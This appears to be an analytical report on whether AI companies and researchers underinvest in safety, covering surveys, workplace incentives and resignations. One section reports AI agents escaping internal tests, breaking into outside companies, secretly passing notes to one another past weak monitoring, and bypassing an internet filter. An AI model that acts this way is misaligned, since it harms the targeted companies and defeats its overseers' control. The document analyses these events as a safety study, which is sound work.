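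One way to tell these motives apart is to check whether a company helps create the conditions it sets for a pause. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and everyone could verify it. The proposals didn't say what would start or end a pause. A company that wanted a pause would have a strong reason to settle those details.

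Anthropic has turned down money over safety at least once, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost the contract. It objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's other military work. Anthropic may have acted partly to protect its reputation, but the refusal shows that a frontier developer can accept a large and certain loss to limit how others use its technology.

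### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents had also breached a second company. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three companies during tests.

The models in these tests lacked some of the protections in the public versions. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off. It had a legitimate reason, because testers can't learn how dangerous a model could be if it refuses to attack anything. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index credited the leading companies with testing versions of their models that don't refuse.

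However, this reason doesn't explain why the companies watched their models so poorly. Evaluators can let a model attempt an attack while recording everything it sends over the internet, and set an alarm for when it contacts a real company. Anthropic ran its tests without the safety monitoring it already applied to public use of its models. OpenAI had some monitoring, but it failed to flag what the agents were doing. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack.

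Anthropic had already paid to develop its monitoring, so adding it to internal tests would probably have cost little. This makes the missing monitoring better evidence of underinvestment than the break-ins, which might have happened to a careful company through bad luck. OpenAI's case is less clear, because better monitoring might have needed new technical work, and even afterwards investigators struggled to review the agents' records. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, described the AI tools they used for this as "super, super unreliable".

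Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused training again in late September, after another escape. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

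Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities, paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is more than the 119 full-time safety staff Glass.ai counted at Anthropic in March, although much of the engineers' new work isn't the kind Glass.ai was trying to count.

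### Why did the companies slow down?

The companies may have made more effort because they would now lose more from another accident, or because they had learned that accidents were more likely than they had thought. A simple example shows why the difference matters.

Suppose that monitoring a company's tests costs $1 million a year and lowers the chance of a break-in by ten percentage points. A break-in costs the company $5 million and its victims $50 million. The monitoring is worth $5.5 million to society but only $500,000 to the company, so a company that considers only its own losses doesn't buy it. Now suppose that public anger raises the company's own loss from the next break-in to $20 million. The monitoring is now worth $2 million to the company, so the company buys it. The danger hasn't changed, and the monitoring was worth its cost to society all along. If this is what happened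 in 2026, the companies had been underinvesting.

Suppose instead that the company used to believe the monitoring would lower the chance of a break-in by only one percentage point. On that belief, the monitoring was worth $550,000 to society, about half its cost, and the company was right not to buy it. After the first break-in, the company learns that the true figure is ten points. Its increase in effort then doesn't show that it had put its own interests first, although it might have learned the true figure sooner if it had looked. But the monitoring is still worth only $500,000 to a company that would lose $5 million in a break-in, so learning the true figure wouldn't be enough to make a selfish company buy it.

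A single accident can justify a large change of mind. A company might think there is a 90% chance that its test environment is secure, in which case the chance of an escape is 1% a year, and a 10% chance that it is insecure, in which case the chance is 50% a year. Overall, it would put the chance of an escape at about 6% a year. After one escape, it should be about 85% sure that the environment is insecure, and should put the chance of another at about 43% a year if it changes nothing. Even a company that had taken the right amount of care beforehand would then stop and make repairs.

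Both explanations are probably partly right. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's second pause came shortly after an agent got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. That did little direct harm, so if it triggered the pause, OpenAI was probably reacting to what it had learned about its defences. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed American government websites. Those incidents gave OpenAI more reason to worry about its standing with the government.

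Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was at least partly in OpenAI's commercial interest, because customers might leave if an agent deleted their files or spent their money without permission. Anthropic also assigned many of its 150 engineers to work that customers would pay for, since customers want a reliable product that keeps their data private. Research on controlling much more capable systems would mostly help people who aren't customers, so extra spending on it would be stronger evidence that a firm is concerned for the public.

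The companies slowed down even though they had strong reasons to hurry. Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. They needed better models to justify the price. But a planned share sale also makes another scandal more expensive, so it isn't obvious whether the plans made them more or less careful.

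The pauses suggest that competition is weaker than in some models of an AI race. In Gan's model, a racing laboratory would accept a two-week delay only if the delay reduced the hazard of catastrophe by roughly four percentage points. OpenAI probably did not expect so large a reduction from its first pause. It presumably had other reasons to stop, or lost less than two weeks because it paused only part of its training. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own in February, but it too later paused some of its training without waiting for a general agreement. A few weeks of partial delay is still far less than Anthropic's old pledge could have required.

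What the companies do once public attention fades could provide more evidence. They will probably return to their old habits gradually if they were mainly reacting to bad publicity, but keep the new precautions until they have better ones if they learned that their defences were weak.

Companies that had no part in the break-ins would also make a useful comparison, because they could learn from the same events while the public anger was mostly directed at OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) noted that in October ByteDance had a new safety department. ByteDance may have learned from the American incidents, or it may only have been preparing for stricter rules, since China had published a new AI safety framework in September that warns about models taking permissions they were not given.

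## Do AI researchers themselves think safety is neglected?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys say society should do more AI safety research. In the latest large survey, from December 2024, 72% wanted society to give it more or much more priority. These answers are evidence about whether people do little about safety because they think the danger is small, which we can't tell from companies' conduct.

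### The same question since 2016

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have surveyed AI researchers four times. They ask whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now, on a scale from "much less" to "much more". They define safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than making it more capable. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019.

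| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted more or much more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

AI Impacts announced the 2024 results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 72% figure is from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

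The big rise came between 2016 and 2019, well before ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, which could explain part of the rise. But AI Impacts kept its wording almost unchanged and still found 70% in 2023, so wording can't explain most of it. The small differences since 2019 could easily be chance, especially as AI Impacts puts most questions to only a random part of its sample.

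Respondents are comparing the amount of safety research they want with the current amount, so someone who wants a fixed amount should stop answering "more" once that amount is reached. Safety research has probably grown a good deal since 2019, yet the share who want more has not fallen. Either the growth was too small to satisfy respondents, or they now want a larger amount than they used to.

About 90% of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply. For a majority of those invited to want more safety research, at least 48% of those who didn't reply would have to want it too. That seems likely, because AI Impacts works hard to attract people who aren't already worried. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it offers $50 for a completed survey, and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In that survey, people who had hardly thought about the social effects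 of very advanced AI gave a median risk of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. The surveys are less informative about staff at frontier developers, who publish less and less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts samples from.

### More safety research, but at whose expense?

Respondents can answer the question by asking for more safety research without saying what society should give up for it, and as AI researchers they might receive some of the funding. Their answers show that they think the work has value, but not whether they think it is worth what society would give up.

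In another question from 2024, AI Impacts asked respondents what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. This comes closer to measuring whether they would sacrifice anything for safety. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If 72% of researchers want more safety research and 63% favor the current pace or a faster one, at least 35% hold both views, and the two needn't conflict.

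Many researchers are also hopeful about AI but seriously worried about it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Someone who holds these views has a reason to want both faster progress and more safety work.

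Support for slowing down may have grown since 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which almost 40% of 103 researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow. But the margin of error is about nine points, and Cybernews recruited its respondents differently, so the poll can't establish that support has grown.

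Respondents may not have had extinction in mind when they asked for more safety research. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. Someone who wants more research on detecting fake videos can answer "more" and still think the risk of extinction is negligible.

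### Concern without much familiarity

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 AI researchers to take a survey, and 111 replied, most of them academics. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field attended. Even if all of them agreed about catastrophic risks, about three quarters of the other respondents must have agreed too.

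However, 42% also agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Both groups must overlap with the 77% who agreed that researchers should be concerned about these risks. At least a fifth of the sample agreed with this and also thought the risks are overstated. So some respondents who thought their profession should be concerned were evidently not very concerned themselves.

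Field also asked about technical terms, including instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, because those help with almost anything. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes might both try to gain computing power and avoid being shut down, although nobody gave them those aims, because each would achieve more with extra computing power and nothing once switched off. The idea is central to the argument that AI could be dangerous without anyone intending it, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

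The least concerned respondents also knew the least about basic AI safety concepts, and Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with those concepts. Ignorance could explain low effort, because researchers who have never heard the argument for a danger won't spend time preventing it, whatever their incentives.

But the link doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who already worry have more reason to read about safety and learn its vocabulary than people who think the subject is nonsense. Job choice could also produce the link, because safety researchers need to know these terms at work and probably chose that work because they were worried. With so few safety researchers in the sample, it would help to know whether the link holds among the academics alone.

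An experiment could separate these explanations. Field ran a suitable one, randomly giving each participant one of four texts about AI and repeating the questions about beliefs afterwards. But with about 28 people per text, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance. A change of mind within one sitting might also fade before it affected anyone's work.

### A dispute about how to ask

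O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the AI Impacts surveys give a distorted picture. They object that the surveys treat researchers as experts with privileged knowledge of the future. They say that asking for the probability of human extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other ways. They also note that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk.

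AI researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. The analysis covered 4,260 completed surveys and compared some answers with polls of the British public. When given a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 87% of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public.

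The 3% figure for existential risk is weaker evidence that researchers dismiss the danger than it seems. No worry dominated, and even the most common, malicious use, came up in only 11% of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control (4%) separately from existential risk. Adding these and the answers about superintelligence, human disempowerment and unspecified dangers to the 3% gives a total of at most 12%, which is still a small minority but about as large as the group worried about malicious use.

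The risk that worries someone most also may not be the one that most deserves more money. Someone may worry every day about losing her job and never about her house burning down, yet still buy fire insurance. Similarly, a researcher can put the chance of human extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as her main worry. The probability is more useful than the ranking for judging underinvestment, because we need to know how much harm a given effort would prevent.

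Grace had already replied to several of these objections in the AI Impacts FAQ. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that every decision to regulate or speed up a technology depends on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. The survey answers also refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

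She considers the method of O'Donovan and colleagues weaker in most ways, partly because their response rate was 4%, against 15% for her 2023 survey. The comparison is a little unfair, because her 15% includes everyone who answered anything, while their 4% counts only the surveys they analysed. Her survey still did much better, since about 14% of the people she invited reached the end, compared with 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues, who offered no payment.

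AI Impacts also varies the wording of its questions to test how much it affects the answers, and on some subjects it affects them a great deal. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every *occupation* only by 2116. The risk estimates varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% for every wording. By 2024, the median for the general question had risen from 5% to 10%.

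One experiment casts more serious doubt on these numbers. Karger and colleagues, whose work Grace discusses, reminded people of some very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than with the usual question. At the value of life used earlier, removing a 5% risk of extinction would be worth $170 trillion to Americans, but removing a risk a million times smaller would be worth only $170 million. Current spending on safety might then be ample.

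Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who meant a tiny number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. In her surveys, people who had thought a lot about the subject put the risk about as high as those who had not, or slightly higher. That makes it less likely that 5% is just a careless way of saying "very small", though it doesn't show that 5% is accurate.

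She concedes that nobody knows how much of the estimate is for extinction itself, because her question also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which people might survive. This matters for Jones's calculation of how much to spend, because he used the survey's medians as though they were the chance that everyone dies.

### Asking to be slowed down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about the automation of AI research. They warned of a real risk that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace.

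People in a race that none of them wants can be expected to ask for a rule that binds everyone, even if they would oppose the same restraint on their own company alone. Some signatories said much the same. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, because society "may need the option", so someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could sign. Signing also carried little professional risk, at least for employees of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. We also don't know how many employees declined. Glass.ai counted more than 11,000 people at four leading companies, so even if all the signatories worked at those companies, they would be about one in eight of the people there.

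Signatories' support for a common limit is fairly good evidence of real concern, even though they might also gain from it. The limit would spare their companies the cost of racing and could make it harder for a smaller rival to catch up, but it would restrict those companies most, and some signatories run them.

Not everyone accepts that competition leaves the companies so little choice. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem and could simply stop, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused partially that summer without waiting for their rivals, which supports his view to some extent. A chief executive who signs the statement can also slow one of the leading companies himself, which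 an engineer can't.

### What these views can show

A researcher can want society to do more about safety while doing nothing herself, without being inconsistent. Suppose that 1,000 researchers could each spend a month on safety work, at a personal cost of $10,000, and that each month of work lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in a billion. If they all did it, the risk would fall by one in a million, which is worth $10 to each of them at $10 million per life. A selfish researcher would therefore refuse even if the other 999 promised to join in. But the work is worth $80 billion to the world and costs only $10 million, about an eighth of a cent per person. She should vote for society to fund the work, and would do it if society paid her.

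This makes it hard to interpret the 72% as a sign of either hypocrisy or readiness to act. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that two thirds of researchers think the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, which they interpret as a desire to take responsibility. That finding is hard to interpret too, because 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and much of the cost of such a rule would fall on companies.

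Some people who see a large risk do act on it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger.

Many other researchers who do little safety work think the risks are small. In 2024, 49% of respondents put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment below 10%, and 28% did not ask for more safety research. Researchers in companies were also more likely than others to tell O'Donovan and colleagues that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This may be because they know the technology better, because people who worry avoid such jobs, or because their stake in the work affects their judgement.

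But disagreement about the size of the risk justifies low effort only if the risk is tiny or the effort would be useless. By the earlier calculation, spending another $1 billion on safety is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by three in ten million, a tiny fraction of even a 1% risk. AI Impacts asks researchers about the risk, but it could be just as useful to ask what they think another $1 billion would achieve.

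A better survey would also ask researchers what they would give up for safety. It could ask whether they would spend a tenth of their working time on it if nobody else did, whether they would do so if all their colleagues had to, and whether they would support a tax to pay other people for the same work. Researchers who would give the time only if their colleagues had to are held back by what others do. Those who support only the tax think the work is worthwhile but don't want to do it themselves, and those who refuse all three probably doubt that the danger is real or that the work would reduce it.

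Researchers' survey answers would be more informative if we could compare them with the same researchers' work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 69,290 papers by topic, many of them from the same conferences that AI Impacts uses to find survey respondents. But AI Impacts promises respondents anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether the people who ask for more safety research are the ones who do it.

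## What stops developers from acting on safety concerns at work?

An engineer who thinks her company's AI system is unsafe can rarely fix it alone. She needs a manager to give her time or delay a release, and she may lose a promotion or her job for asking. The manager may also lose much less from an accident than the company would. A company can therefore put less effort into safety than would be best even for its own profits.

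Suppose an accident would cost a company $20 million and its victims another $80 million. Two more weeks of testing would cost the company $500,000 and lower the chance of an accident by five percentage points. The tests are worth $5 million to society and $1 million to the company, more than they cost in either case. But the manager in charge gets a $50,000 bonus if the product comes out on time, and an accident would cost him only $200,000 in future pay. The tests are worth $10,000 to him, less than the bonus he would lose by delaying, so he releases the product on time.

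Most of the evidence on whether real workplaces are like this comes from interviews and surveys.

### What happened when engineers objected

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system someone wanted them to work on. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Some interviewees described what they did about a concern and how it turned out:

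| Concern | What the engineer did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in safety simulations for construction cranes | Reported it | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| An app that tracked workers' location all the time | Proposed tracking them only on site | The manager shared the concern but said the change was too much work |
| Rounded coordinates that could wrongly deny people flood insurance | Proposed a further check for borderline cases | The client refused, the manager threatened to fire him, and he quit |
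| A rushed update to hospital software | Told the manager to fire him, because he wouldn't do it | Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary |
| A system to identify people by their faces | Argued that the team had too few staff for it | The project switched to checking whether two pictures show the same person |

In the crane and face recognition cases, what the engineer wanted also suited the company. Several well-known crane accidents had made the company nervous about its simulations, and the new face recognition project was easier than the old one. The location and insurance fixes would have required extra work or annoyed a client. Objecting to a whole business was harder still. One engineer at a payday lender said that raising his concern would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

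A few answers also bear on how easily developers who refuse work or leave can be replaced. One person turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. But a contractor heard that his client cancelled a project after he resigned, and another engineer thought his project had probably failed without him because nobody else on it knew enough about software. An engineer on a small team can evidently be hard to replace.

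Widder and colleagues recruited participants through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup, and people without concerns had little reason to respond. The study therefore can't show how common such concerns are or how often objections succeed. It also relies only on the engineers' accounts of what happened.

### Launches, metrics and promotions

Some companies employ people to raise these concerns. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Coworkers were mostly friendly to the ethics staff and said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff usually had no authority to change a product, so they had to persuade the managers who did.

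Those managers had launch deadlines, which senior executives set partly to impress investors. The managers often asked for an ethics review only after the team had trained its model, when changes were expensive and might delay the launch. Several interviewees said that reviews worked much better at the design stage. The deadlines left little time for changes and also encouraged teams to put off the review.

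Companies also judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users. One interviewee had interned at a company that wanted people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, and his job was to study the benefits of slowing them down. To persuade the company, he had to prove that it would lose more money without the change than with it. He never saw evidence strong enough to prove this. The managers' demand was reasonable, because a safety team that never has to justify a delay could hold up useful products for no benefit, but the company didn't demand the same proof that its usual approach was safe.

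Prevented accidents are also hard to see. If a reviewer delays ten launches and prevents one accident, her manager sees the delays but can't tell that she prevented anything. Promotions depended on the team's measures, so ethics work could slow a career even when everyone agreed it was useful. Frequent reorganisations made this worse, because staff who relied on personal contacts had to start again each time. The intern had three bosses in three months. A manager who expects to move on before a fault appears has less reason to look for it, although the study didn't test this.

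In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) reported similar obstacles after interviewing 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 about their work on responsible AI. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or a legal requirement. Some staff made use of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One interviewee said that people often responded to a new concern by asking whose job it was.

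Eleven of the 26 did this work outside their official jobs. Many volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in their performance reviews, and some risked their careers. They gained little from the work or even lost by it, so they can't have been purely selfish. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model close to release, and the company created a full-time team because of what they found. Companies that rewarded such work would presumably get more of it, including from people who aren't in a position to volunteer.

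### Careful work that earns little credit

The AI field also rewards work on models more than work on data. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and Africa who used AI for purposes such as detecting cancer, predicting landslides and preventing suicide. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data leads to further problems later. For example, some teams used very clean images to train a model to detect eye disease, and it then failed in real use because of small specks of dust.

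The interviewees knew that good data mattered, and they cared about the people their systems were for. But developers gain more recognition for a new model than for careful data work, and the consequences of bad data often appear only after the model is in use. Many of those consequences affected their own teams, which had to redo work or abandon projects. So part of the problem is that companies ignore harm to strangers, but the rewards for individuals also lead developers to neglect work that would benefit their own projects.

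The 92% figure doesn't measure how many of these failures better rewards would have prevented. Some developers also lacked training in data work, and some struggled to work with doctors and other specialists. The same problem with rewards may still exist in AI safety. A researcher can become known for publishing a new safety method, but she will probably gain less from checking someone else's safety tests or keeping a monitoring system running, even when that would prevent more harm.

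### What an objection can cost

High pay makes it easier for developers to object because they can build up savings, but it also gives them more to lose. Some respondents in *It's about power* found it easier to act because they had savings or nobody to support, and one had just received life insurance money after his father died. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew for *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) that people will ignore a lot if they earn more than a million dollars a year.

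Many AI companies pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees receive them in stages if they stay. Suppose an engineer is due to receive $900,000 in shares over the next three years and has a 10% chance of losing her job if she raises a concern. Raising it then costs her $90,000 on average, unless her next employer makes up for the lost shares. A famous researcher can probably negotiate that, but a junior engineer may not be able to. Shares she already owns can also discourage her from speaking up, because public criticism might lower their value.

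For some people, losing a job also means leaving the country. An engineer on an American H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days to find a new employer. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees said that Indian engineers on these visas take whatever job they can get, and that he would never resign without another job to go to. Another interviewee, who worked in foreign aid, feared that raising a concern would damage his career. When he raised one, a director told him that his career in the sector was more or less over.

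Employees may also have signed agreements not to discuss their work. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company then released former employees from the promise. But employees deciding whether to sign couldn't have known that OpenAI wouldn't carry out the threat.

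Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team who lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) discusses her case and Microsoft's layoffs of ethics staff. Microsoft said in its defense that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI elsewhere in the company. Even if both companies had good reasons, other employees may have concluded that ethics work was risky.

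Most of this evidence comes from what people believe affected them, so it doesn't show how many more would have acted if they'd had a secure visa or no shares at stake. People may also say they stayed silent for money when they weren't very worried, or that they weren't worried when they were afraid to speak up.

IT Brew describes a study by researchers in Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half had regretted the social effects of something they worked on for their current employer, and 74% would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". So at least about a quarter had felt such regret and would still build the feature. But the researchers gave the example of a security feature that surveils citizens, which some developers may have considered justified.

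In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 people who work on software, in August 2024 and January 2025. Respondents often lacked the support to deal with ethical problems. Women, disabled people and people who weren't white reported more concerns, but also felt more able to act on them. By contrast, Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that people from marginalised groups faced greater risks when they spoke up. The difference may come from the samples, since about a third of Olson and colleagues' respondents lived in Africa and many worked outside the largest technology companies.

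Companies could measure some of these effects with records they already have. If employees report more concerns soon after a large block of shares vests, or soon after they get permanent residence, then money or visas were probably keeping them quiet. Companies would need to count only concerns that existed before those events, because people might also change jobs or take on new responsibilities around the same time, and so have new concerns to report.

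### From unfair algorithms to catastrophes

None of these studies is mainly about catastrophic risk, and the interviews took place when AI was less capable than it is now. The studies also provide little evidence about frontier developers. Only one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees worked for a very large technology company at the time, and the smallest company in Ali and colleagues' sample had about 6,000 employees, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had in 2022.

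Some of these obstacles are probably worse for catastrophic risks. A team that worries about unfair loan decisions can compare the decisions for different groups, and the people who lose out can complain. A team that worries about extinction has neither kind of evidence, because the harm hasn't happened. The intern couldn't prove that a platform was already causing harm, and a safety researcher will find it even harder to prove that next year's model will cause a disaster. Launch deadlines are an equal obstacle for both kinds of harm. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #13* reports that Meta automated its safety reviews to release products sooner, though an automated review isn't necessarily less careful.

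Other differences, however, make it easier to act on concerns about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers have large safety teams, and some of their leaders have publicly warned about extinction, so an employee with the same worry is hardly an outsider. Many employees can also easily find another job. A catastrophe would also hurt the manager who ignored the warning, while an unfair loan decision probably wouldn't.

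The type of objection probably matters more than whether the harm is catastrophic. At a company whose chief executive signs warnings about AI, an engineer can say that AI might kill everyone without much risk to her job. It may be much riskier to say that her own team should miss next month's launch because its tests were inadequate. The studies of ethics staff cover this second kind of objection, so they are most useful for predicting how specific complaints will fare inside a frontier developer.

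Some developers stay silent because they haven't noticed a problem. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) draws on interviews with 40 developers, who had some authority to intervene but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. A director interviewed by Ali and colleagues had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms. Changing his bonus might not have helped unless he first believed there were problems to look for.

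### Those who spoke in public

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone this decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his claim that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but used more moderate words with the press. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of focusing on beating each other.

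Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have started to vest after six. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. If he had wanted only money and attention, he could have waited two months and had both. This makes it more likely that he was sincere, though he gained a very large audience and still owns shares in OpenAI. Even if he was sincere, he could be wrong about the danger.

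In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was skipping precautions in 2026, and somewhat better evidence about what its staff believed. His comment in Anthropic's favour is especially credible, since it weakened his own case.

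Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon left the company and Hubinger stayed. A worried researcher might stay because he thinks his work reduces the danger, because he thinks someone worse would replace him, or because he wants the money, so we can't infer his reason from how worried he is.

Anthropic has responded to demands that it stop on its own by arguing that less careful developers would then set the pace. Coxon thought such fears sometimes went too far, describing what felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, employees overestimate how replaceable their company is and so underestimate what slowing down would achieve. But he gave no evidence about what OpenAI or Chinese companies would do if Anthropic slowed down.

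Some employees leave AI companies for reasons other than safety. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the world was in peril, three of his colleagues had also just left. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reported that those three seemed to be staying in or near the AI industry, and joked that Sharma's shares might have just vested. Axios presumes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, waited until they had their shares. If departures do cluster after vesting dates, shares probably delay protests, but employees who are unhappy for ordinary reasons also wait for their shares.

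In long, confidential interviews that Qureshi describes on the Effective Altruism Forum, researchers at frontier developers gave a wider range of reasons for staying. Many acknowledged the risks but kept building AI. Some were optimistic about what it would do for humanity, and some thought its development was inevitable. Others feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" if they missed their chance to get rich, or hoped to build a worthy successor to humanity. The fear of an underclass and the belief in inevitability fit the explanation based on incentives and replaceability. But the optimists and those who want a successor might carry on even if they owned no shares and their employer had no competitors.

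These interviewees had less reason to protect their employers' image than people who speak under their own names. But they also chose to talk, and people with strong or unusual views may be more willing to do that. Four leading companies employ more than 11,000 people, and a few resignations and interviews can't show how many of the others are worried, content, or keeping quiet. An anonymous survey of everyone who leaves, with the same questions at every company, would be more informative than another famous resignation.

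### What has changed behaviour?

Ethical principles are easy to write down, and Rakova and colleagues cite a count of 84 sets for AI alone. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical decisions at work and asked what they would do. Telling participants to consider the code had no detectable effect on their answers.

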